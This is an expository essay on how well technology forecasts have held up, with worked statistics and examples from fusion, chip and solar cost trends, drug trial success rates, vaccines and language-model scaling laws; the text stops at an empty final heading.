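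In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a famous forecast for magnetic fusion, in which the date of a demonstration power plant depended on funding. Under the plan, the highest of five funding levels would lead to a plant by about 1990, and the next three by about 1993, 1998 and 2005. At the lowest level, roughly constant funding, a working plant might never be built. US spending later fell below that level.

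The plan doesn't prove that money was the only obstacle to fusion, though supporters of fusion sometimes cite it as proof. Nobody provided the money, so nobody can check the plan's four dates against results. The plan also predates any tokamak the size of JET, and its assumptions about the physics could have been far too optimistic, as those of NIF's designers later were. Only its warning about low funding has been tested, and so far that has held up.

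Private companies now promise much faster progress, but their dates have slipped too. In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems said that its tokamak SPARC would show a gain above 1 by 2025. In January 2026 it was still assembling the machine and expected to switch it on in 2027. A two-year delay is short for a fusion project, but the original forecast covered only four years.

SPARC could also test the confinement formula before ITER does. Its radius is less than a third of ITER's, but its magnetic field is more than twice as strong. Its designers used the same 1998 formula to project a gain of about 11. A good result would support the formula at high magnetic fields, but would be much weaker evidence that it holds for a machine of ITER's size.

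## Computer chips and solar panels: extrapolating a measured trend

Cost forecasts for computer chips and solar panels are much easier to check than ITER's confinement formula, because researchers get a new data point every year and have similar records for dozens of other products. Most of these forecasts simply extrapolate a trend. They have been more accurate than one might expect, and statisticians can estimate roughly how far off they will be.

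### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild, pointed out that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year. He expected this to continue for at least another ten years. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* confirms that the trend slowed as he forecast.

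Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components on a chip by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Someone who extended the 1965 rate from 1975 to 1985 would have been right that chips would keep improving exponentially, but would have overestimated the number of components in 1985 by a factor of about 32.

Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computing were unusually good, probably largely because computing followed a trend of this kind.

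Wright's law is older. It is named after Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published a study of aeroplane production costs in 1936, and it holds that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If that percentage is 20% and the thousandth unit costs £100, the two-thousandth will cost £80 and the four-thousandth £64. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that Ford's Model T followed this pattern quite well. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only cheaper ways of making a fixed design, so people who apply his law to solar panels, whose design keeps changing, are extending it beyond the case he studied.

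The two laws have different implications for policy. Government subsidies for solar panels might bring costs down sooner if costs depend on how many panels people have made, but not if they depend only on the date.

### Why the two laws forecast equally well

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, backtested these two laws and four rivals on cost and production records for 62 technologies. One rival, Goddard's law, linked cost to annual production, on the assumption that costs fall only through economies of scale. Another was Wright's law with a one-year delay, and the other two were combinations of these laws.

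Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra adjustable constant had let it fit random variation in the past data, which did not help predict later data.

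Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Wright's and Moore's laws did almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too, as the economist Devendra Sahal had suggested in 1979. For example, *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen by roughly 10% a year over several decades while output has grown by 44% a year. At that growth rate cumulative production doubles every 1.9 years, during which the cost falls by about 18%. The same record therefore fits both Moore's law, with a 10% fall each year, and Wright's law, with an 18% fall for each doubling.

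The two laws' forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If cumulative production grew by 10% a year, it would take over seven years to double, and Wright's law would predict that costs fall by less than 3% a year. Moore's law would still predict 10%. Way and colleagues point out that the growth of a successful technology eventually slows as its market fills up, so this difference will matter for solar power at some point.

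Wright's law may also get cause and effect partly backwards, because people buy more of a product when it becomes cheaper. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) mentions this problem but leaves it aside. Its backtests also use the later production figures, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. Forecasters who agree on how much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production can still disagree about whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* finds that for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water, reasonable choices about this lead to very different cost projections.

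### How to calculate the likely error

A forecast that solar modules (finished panels) will cost 37 cents per watt in ten years is not much use unless we know whether it might be wrong by 10% or by a factor of ten. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a way to calculate this. They use the natural logarithm of cost, because a constant percentage fall then becomes a straight line, and assume that it changes like this:

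log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + *n*

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n* is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. For solar modules μ is about −0.10 and *K* about 0.15. The price therefore falls by about 10% in a typical year, but a 5% rise or a 22% fall is not unusual.

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each shock is permanent, since the next year's change starts from the current price. Nagy and colleagues had instead drawn a line through all the past data and assumed that costs would return to it. Solar costs had risen in the years before their data ended in 2009, so their forecast began with a sudden drop back to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

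To make a forecast, they average the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extend the latest cost at that rate for *t* years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **New shocks.** Each future year adds a shock with variance *K*². The variances of independent shocks add up, so after *t* years they contribute *K*²*t*.
- **A wrong drift.** An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast repeats the same mistake every year, so after *t* years the error is *t* times as large and its variance *t*² times as large, or *K*²*t*²/*m*.

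Together these give:

error variance ≈ *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

(This is approximate because forecasters must also estimate *K* from the data, which adds noticeable error when the record is short.)

With *K* = 0.15, thirty years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 100/30) = 0.30, and the standard error is its square root, 0.55. This error is in the logarithm of cost, so it corresponds to a factor of e^0.55 ≈ 1.7 in the cost itself. The true cost will be within that factor of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. For a forecast twenty years ahead, the factor is 2.4.

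The second source of error is larger than the first when the forecast period, *t*, is longer than the data record, *m*. With only five years of data, the ten-year factor would be about 2.3 instead of 1.7. This is a serious problem for trend lines in AI, many of which cover only a few years.

### Good and bad years come in runs

The simple formula still makes forecasts look too reliable, because it treats each year's shock as independent of the last. In practice, a year of unusually slow progress tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock. The error variance becomes:

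*K*²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m* + θ²)(*t* + *t*²/*m*)]

If θ is zero, this is the same as the simple formula. Farmer and Lafond settled on 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance of long forecasts. For a module that costs $1 a watt today, with the same *K* and thirty years of data, the forecasts are:

| Years ahead | Forecast price | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, correlated shocks | Range with correlated shocks |
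|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.37 | 1.7 | 2.1 | $0.18 to $0.77 |
| 20 | $0.14 | 2.4 | 3.2 | $0.04 to $0.44 |

They tested the method on 53 technologies by going back to each past year in the records and forecasting from only the five yearly changes before it. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicted, although beyond eleven years there was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

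The test is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, they got about 0.25, which made the predicted errors too small. The higher value may be compensating for something the model leaves out. But they got a good match across twenty forecast lengths by adjusting only one number, which was not guaranteed to work.

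*K* varies enormously between technologies, and those that improve faster also tend to be more erratic. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and *K* give the following, assuming thirty years of data and correlated shocks:

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | *K* | Error factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 2.1 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 3.2 |
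| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 0.38 | 6.4 |

At its usual rate, DRAM would become about ninety times cheaper in ten years. That is much larger than the error factor of 6.4, so a forecaster could be confident that DRAM would get much cheaper without having much idea of the price.

From 2013 data, Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They expected prices to fall 10% a year. Solar prices fell 14% a year over the past decade, according to International Renewable Energy Agency data cited by Woodwell Climate (2026). A forecast of 10% a year would have given a price about 1.6 times too high at the end of the decade, which is well within the error the formula allows.

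### Trends against experts

Experts know about new factories, laboratory results and planned subsidies, which could make their forecasts more accurate than those from a formula based only on past prices. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this for six energy technologies. It compared experts' earlier forecasts of 2019 costs with forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws that used only data available when the forecasts started.

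The formulas outperformed the experts in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts tended to give ranges that were too narrow. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reviews of expert forecasts found the same overconfidence.

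This is limited evidence, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the six technologies benefited from some of the same policies, so they are not six independent tests. The formulas' forecasts were also too pessimistic for five of the six.

The computer models that inform climate policy did much worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years the gap adds up:

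| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020, as a share of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 77% |
| Upper limit of all projections | 6% | 54% |
| Long-run trend | 10% | 35% |
| Actual | 15% | 20% |

The average projection was therefore almost four times the actual value, while continuing the long-run trend would have given less than twice the actual value. Way and colleagues also mention that a forecast made in 2010 using Wright's law, not a backtest, came much closer than any of the models.

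Many of the climate models already contained Wright's law, but the modellers had also limited how fast countries could build solar power and set "floor costs" below which its price could never fall. They did this because some of the models calculate a plan for the whole energy system at once, and without limits that plan would have cheap solar power being built at a physically or socially impossible speed. But nobody knew what the right limits were, and every limit made the forecast more pessimistic. Solar power has since become cheaper than several of the supposed floors.

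In their defence, the modellers call their results projections, not forecasts, meaning that they show what would follow from certain assumptions. But governments still have to use some estimate of future costs, and it is hard to see why they would want one that leaves out most of the fall. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, found that cost projections for solar, wind and batteries are still too high. The review covered 40 studies and 150 scenarios, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025).

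Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

### Technologies that did not get cheaper

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By 2013 solar modules were about 2,330 times cheaper than in 1956, after inflation. Over a similar period, Farmer and Lafond report, the cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, even though companies had built hundreds of reactors. Someone who applied Wright's law to both technologies in 1960 would have been badly wrong about nuclear power, and could not have used the law to tell which forecast would fail.

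The backtests largely avoid this problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined cane sugar. They chose which to remove using the full record, so their test relies on knowledge that a forecaster at the start of a technology's life would not have had. Even the original 66 were mainly technologies with published data, and people may be more likely to keep careful records of a technology that is improving. Way and colleagues think the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant.

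This objection is strong for any new technology with only a few years of data, but weaker for solar panels today, since we have decades of evidence that they belong to the improving group.

A forecaster can sometimes rule out a trend by looking at what makes up a cost. Fuel accounts for about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and Farmer and Lafond find that the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. A typical plant turns about a third of the coal's heat into electricity. Carnot's limit leaves some room for improvement, but even doubling the plant's efficiency would only halve the fuel cost, whereas the price of solar modules typically halves in about seven years.

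Researchers have also looked for features that make a technology likely to get cheaper. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts to rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each one must be adapted to its site, then forecast its costs from how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges it produced overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the method on technologies whose costs they could already look up.

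### The clock-speed stall

A trend can also stop after holding for decades. For a long time, chips got faster as transistors got smaller. Farmer and Lafond note that people took Moore's law to imply that computing speed would double every 18 months. Much of the gain in speed came from higher clock speeds, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's 486 processor ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and by the end of 2002 its Pentium 4 ran at about 3 gigahertz. At that rate, processors would have passed 100 gigahertz by about 2012, but the fastest ordinary desktop processors that year ran at around 4 gigahertz. A forecast based on the trend would have been about 25 times too high.

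The trend had depended on a relationship that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same proportion, it switches faster but each square millimetre of the chip produces no more heat. By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because small transistors leak too much current when switched off. Raising the clock speed now made the chip hotter, and cooling it soon became impractical.

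Transistors kept shrinking, so Moore's original forecast about the number of components held up for much longer than the trend in clock speeds. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. In 2002 the two trends would have looked about equally reliable on a graph, and only someone who knew why clock speeds were rising had reason to trust that trend less.

### Sudden jumps

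Technologies can also jump far ahead of their trends. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the histories of more than thirty measures of technological performance for such jumps. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Ten events each produced a jump of more than a century on at least one measure. They include the first nuclear weapons, the copper oxide that superconducts at 93 K, and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was almost twice as long as the previous record.

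AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so we can't use the share of its trends with jumps to estimate how common jumps are in general. But it did find that a technology can make a century's worth of progress in a single step, which would be practically impossible in a random walk with ordinary shocks.

Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, found little sign of extreme shocks in their data. The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Farmer and Lafond followed the cost of products that companies were already selling. A factory that makes millions of panels usually improves a little at a time, and even a brilliant new design has to compete with the old one on price. AI Impacts mostly followed records, such as the longest bridge or the most powerful explosive, and a single unusual project can break one. We should therefore expect more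 surprises when forecasting the best that anyone can do than when forecasting what an ordinary product will cost.

### Did the chip industry make Moore's law come true?

Moore's law may have been reliable partly because the chip industry believed in it. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and machines from many companies, none of which wants to be ready two years before the others. From the early 1990s, American chip makers published a shared roadmap that set out what each part of the industry would need to achieve and by when. The roadmap later became international and continued until the mid-2010s. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a strong reason to spend what was needed to keep up.

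If so, the forecast was partly a plan, and its accuracy is weaker evidence about whether people can predict technologies that nobody is coordinating. But the roadmap can't explain the whole trend, because components per chip had been growing exponentially for about thirty years before it existed. Nagy and colleagues also found the same general pattern, usually at a slower pace, in products such as chemicals and beer, whose makers had no comparable schedule.

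The roadmap's forecasts also failed when chips ran into physical limits. In the early 2000s it still projected that clock speeds would rise well above 10 gigahertz within about a decade. The same companies that were successfully coordinating on smaller transistors were also working towards that target, and missed it by a wide margin.

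## Drug development: forecasting the outcome of trials

Drug developers have to forecast whether their next drug will work at all, whereas chip makers could usually assume that the next chip would work and had to forecast only its performance and cost. About nine in ten drug candidates tested in people never reach the market. Experts are poor at predicting which ones will, although the total across the industry is fairly predictable.

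Researchers test a candidate drug in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people. In Phase I, they give it to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, mainly to check that it is safe. In Phase II, they give it to a small number of patients to look for a benefit and find the right dose. Phase III involves many more patients, usually assigned at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. If the results are good, the company asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

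### Why theory rarely predicts a benefit

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, called the target. Chemists can measure how tightly a molecule attaches, and can sometimes calculate it before making the molecule. But a drug that attaches tightly may still not help the patient. The protein may be a by-product of the disease instead of a cause, the body may compensate for its loss, or the drug may also disturb something else. Nobody has equations that can predict these effects in a whole patient.

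Developers therefore test drugs on animals first, as the Wrights tested model wings, but a mouse is a less faithful model of a person than a small wing is of a large one. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries that researchers had tested on rodents, identified 83 drugs that went on to human trials and had a known regulatory status. Only three were clear successes, meaning new drugs that regulators approved for that injury, and another four succeeded with caveats.

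In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined 32 publications on drug failures since 1963. On average, biological problems, mostly a lack of benefit or poor safety, accounted for 77% of failures in human trials. They see this as evidence of the limits of animal testing. Several of them belong to organisations that campaign against animal experiments or develop alternatives, and in *Six decades of evidence* they replied to a critic who disputed their interpretation. Data on failures in human trials alone can't settle this dispute, because they leave out the harmful or ineffective candidates that animal tests correctly stopped.

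### Fifty years of success rates

Filipova and colleagues also calculated how many candidates failed between Phase I and approval. Turned round into success rates, their figures are:

| Period | Average success rate | Range across data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–1969 | 10% | 2–23% |
| 1970s | 19% | 11–30% |
| 1980s | 20% | 15–31% |
| 1990s | 12% | 2–19% |
| 2000s | 9% | 5–14% |
| 2010–2017 | 9% | 6–22% |

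The average success rate stayed within a factor of about two for half a century, while biologists learned to read genomes and chemists learned to screen huge numbers of molecules. But a twofold difference matters a great deal to an investor, and the rate still changes. *Trends in clinical success rates*, by Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, reports rates between 7.5% and 16.4% in five periods from 1996 to 2014. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* reports a drop from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7% more recently.

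Phase II has the lowest success rate. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites industry averages of 40–65% for Phase I and 29% for Phase II, from the data company PitchBook. If half of all candidates pass Phase I and 29% of those pass Phase II, about 15 in every 100 reach Phase III. If seven to ten of the original 100 are to win approval, about half to two-thirds of those 15 must pass Phase III and the regulator's review.

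The base rate also depends heavily on the reference class. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase I at 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. The rate varies even among cancer drugs. *A cross-sectional study on the first-in-human trials of anticancer drugs* counted 27 approvals among 261 drugs first tested in the United States between 2007 and 2017, or 10.3%, and six among the 22 first tested in Japan.

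### Totals without winners

If an analyst gives each of 200 candidates entering Phase I a 10% chance of approval, the expected number of approvals is 20. If the outcomes are independent, the actual number will be between about 16 and 24 roughly two-thirds of the time. The analyst can forecast the total quite well without knowing which candidates will succeed. A wrong base rate could cause a larger error than chance usually does. If the true rate were 6.7%, the expected total would be only about 13.

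*Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the health-data company IQVIA's research institute, used past success rates and the drugs now in late-stage testing to forecast that an average of 70 to 80 new drugs a year will launch worldwide over the next five years. The forecast is plausible but not very ambitious, since companies launched 388 in the previous five years, or about 78 a year, which is already within the forecast range.

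Totals that also depend on money are harder to forecast. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell estimates that the number had fallen roughly a hundredfold by 2010, even though DNA sequencing and other research tools had become vastly cheaper.

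That decline seems to have stopped. If it had continued, a billion dollars in 2025 would have produced less than a third as many drugs as in 2010. The FDA approved 21 new drugs in 2010 and 59 in 2018, while research spending grew much more slowly. The trend had held for sixty years, far longer than most of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond studied, yet nothing in it showed that it was about to end. Development is still slow. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports that in 2025 human trials took as long, from start to finish, as at any point in the past decade.

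### Asking the oncologists

Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues tested whether cancer specialists can predict which trials will succeed better than a base rate can. They asked 137 oncologists who specialised in lung, colorectal or genitourinary cancer for the probability that each of five ongoing randomised trials in their own specialty would achieve its main goal.

The oncologists' average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. A formula based on past success rates scored 0.19. Averaging the oncologists' forecasts improved their score only to 0.25. Their average forecast of 34% was close to the actual success rate of 40%. But given one successful trial and one unsuccessful trial, they rated the successful one higher only about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

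The test covered few trials, and Kimmelman warned in The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial* that better incentives might have changed the result. His group later got a more encouraging result. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,217 forecasts on 25 trials from 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma. The specialists scored 0.21 to 0.22 and ranked a successful trial above an unsuccessful one at least 70% of the time. A short training exercise made no clear difference. Oncologists probably have some forecasting skill, but a patient or funder could easily overestimate it.

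Researchers were no better at forecasting their own trials. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the leaders of newly registered trials in many areas of medicine:

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Score from always giving the past rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
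| Trial succeeds on its main outcome | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trial recruits all its patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Trial finishes on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The trial leaders did worst at predicting the timetable, the part they had most control over. The scoring was strict, since a trial that finished even a day late counted as late, but the leaders knew what date they had registered. Only 17% of those invited replied, so the results may not be typical.

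Kimmelman told The ASCO Post that it would be pointless to run randomised trials with completely predictable results. Doctors consider it ethical to assign patients at random only while experts are uncertain which treatment is better. These forecasting studies therefore test experts on questions selected for being difficult, and oncologists may be much better at rejecting hopeless treatments before a trial begins.

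### Two vaccine forecasts

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. In her statement, which McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues in public health, she said that a new way to mass-produce the virus would make a vaccine possible. She hoped to have one "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official paper from the same day, said more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing by then.

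Heckler forecast when vaccine testing would start, and she was off by about a year, as the first American trial began in 1987. People often remember her forecast as a promise of a finished vaccine, and *The Cause of Aids* (Apple, 2024) calls her "woefully wrong" about a vaccine coming soon. More than forty years later, no candidate has proved good enough for regulators to license. A forecast that testing will start is very weak evidence that the product will work.

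In 2020, forecasters erred in the other direction, expecting COVID-19 vaccines later than they arrived. *A Revisit to the Research Updates of Drugs, Vaccines, and Bioinformatics Approaches* notes that past vaccines had taken 4 to 28 years, and cites a New York Times estimate that a COVID-19 vaccine could be available in 2036 if it went through all the usual steps. Experts who allowed for the emergency estimated 12 to 18 months, according to *A review of COVID-19 vaccines in development* (Sanicas, Sanicas and colleagues, 2020), which was too long only by months. Pfizer announced on 9 November 2020 that its vaccine was about 90% effective, and Britain authorised it in early December, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

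*Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19* describes a survey of more than 1,000 virus researchers in May 2020. Most thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months, which proved correct. They considered the Oxford University and Moderna vaccine candidates the most promising, and both worked. They did worse on treatments. They didn't expect steroids such as dexamethasone to matter much, but within weeks a large British trial showed that dexamethasone saved lives.

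Heckler reasoned in 1984 that because scientists had identified HIV, they could make a vaccine against it. Much the same reasoning worked for COVID-19 in 2020, but the viruses were very different. Most people recover from COVID-19, which showed that the immune system could defeat it, and research on related coronaviruses had already identified a good protein for a vaccine to target. People almost never clear HIV on their own, so vaccine designers had no natural recovery to imitate. HIV also mutates very quickly and hides inside the cells it infects. Much of this was unknown in 1984.

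The efforts to develop COVID-19 and HIV vaccines also differed. *Expedited COVID-19 vaccine trials* counts more than 160 vaccine candidates. Governments paid for factories before trial results were in, companies overlapped stages they normally run one after another, and the virus was so widespread that trials recorded enough infections within months. These conditions explain why COVID-19 vaccines arrived in under a year instead of several, but they can't explain most of the contrast with HIV, because researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for decades with large budgets.

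### Genetic evidence as a partial theory

Genetics can provide some of the missing theory. People naturally carry different versions of the gene for a given protein, so comparing their health is in effect a small version of the drug experiment, in people instead of mice. If people with a less active version get a certain disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein may help prevent or treat that disease.

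*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) compared genetic databases with records of 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without. The advantage was greatest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in Phase I. This is what one would expect if genetic evidence helps researchers choose the right target.

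If the overall success rate is 10%, a ratio of 2.6 means success rates of roughly 23% for candidates with genetic support and 9% for the rest. That is a large gain for a company choosing between projects, but about three in four of the supported candidates would still fail. It is harder still to start from the genes and predict which will lead to a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of the 19 genes with the clearest causal link were targets of marketed drugs. Of 217 genes from broader genetic surveys before 2020, only one was the target of a marketed drug without also having that clearer kind of evidence.

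The ratio also relies mostly on genetic evidence that scientists discovered after the drug programme had begun, which a forecaster at the time could not have used. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019) found in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* that genetic evidence predicted later successes in the clearest cases, diseases caused by a single gene.

Its exact size is less certain. *ct-validation*, which describes a framework for checking such claims, reproduced the original result at 2.63, but the ratio fell to about 1.6 when a combined set of public trial records replaced the commercial ones. A single, carefully curated public source gave 2.92, so the ratio depends a good deal on how one records trial outcomes.

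### AI-designed candidates

Companies now use AI to choose targets and design molecules, and early results suggest that this helps most in Phase I. Roland reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year window, substantially more than among comparable programmes without AI. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to compare. The sample was small, and success rates across the industry had not changed.

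Two other analyses give higher Phase I success rates, of 80% to 90%, and put Phase II at about 40%. According to BioSpace, PitchBook considers 40% an improvement on the industry average of 29%, while Boston Consulting Group, according to ProMarket, treats about 40% as ordinary. PitchBook's companies had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten had been in Phase II, 40% would mean four successes, compared with about three at the industry average.

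A gain limited to Phase I would fit how companies use AI. According to Roland, most of the programmes used it to design a molecule, usually for a known target, and fewer used it to find a new target. A better-designed molecule may well be safer, but it won't help patients if the target has little to do with their disease. If the Phase I success rate rose from 50% to 75% and nothing else changed, the overall rate would rise from about 10% to 15%. No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), so nobody can yet check whether the early advantage lasts until approval.

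## AI training runs: predicting large models from small ones

Companies that train large language models can forecast a model's average error quite accurately before training it, but they are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do. Drug companies face a similar limit, since they can forecast roughly how many of their candidates will succeed but not which ones.

Developers need forecasts because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues explain in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They therefore have to choose its settings using experiments on smaller models.

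### Loss, parameters, data and compute

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. If the model gave that token a probability of *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. The training loss is the average penalty. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

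The loss depends mainly on the number of parameters, *N* (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the number of training tokens, *D*. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, a total called the compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more.

### Two scaling laws and two recommendations

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends covering more than seven orders of magnitude. It recommended training very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. For every tenfold increase in compute, it advised making the model 5.5 times larger but using only 1.8 times as many tokens.

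Developers built larger and larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on about half a token per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. A tenfold increase in compute should therefore make both about 3.2 times larger. With a thousandfold increase, the model would be 32 times larger under Hoffmann's rule, compared with 166 times under Kaplan's.

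Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula for the loss:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The published values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives:

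1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. The researchers tested their advice by predicting that the same compute would be better spent on a model a quarter of the size with more than four times the data. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

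### Why the recommendations differed

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the learning rate, or step size. Developers normally reduce it gradually so that the network makes small adjustments at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and judged shorter training by the losses partway through. At that point a run had not yet made its small final adjustments, so its loss was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training look worse than it was, so at small budgets the best choice seemed to be a tiny model trained for a long time. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with budget than it really does.

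Many of Kaplan's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. They tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A scaling law describes the best loss a model of each size can reach, and researchers don't measure that loss if they don't search hard enough for good settings.

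Loss fell smoothly with scale, as Kaplan and colleagues said, but the rule they extrapolated from this trend was wrong, and developers who followed it spent enormous sums on models of the wrong size.

### The refit

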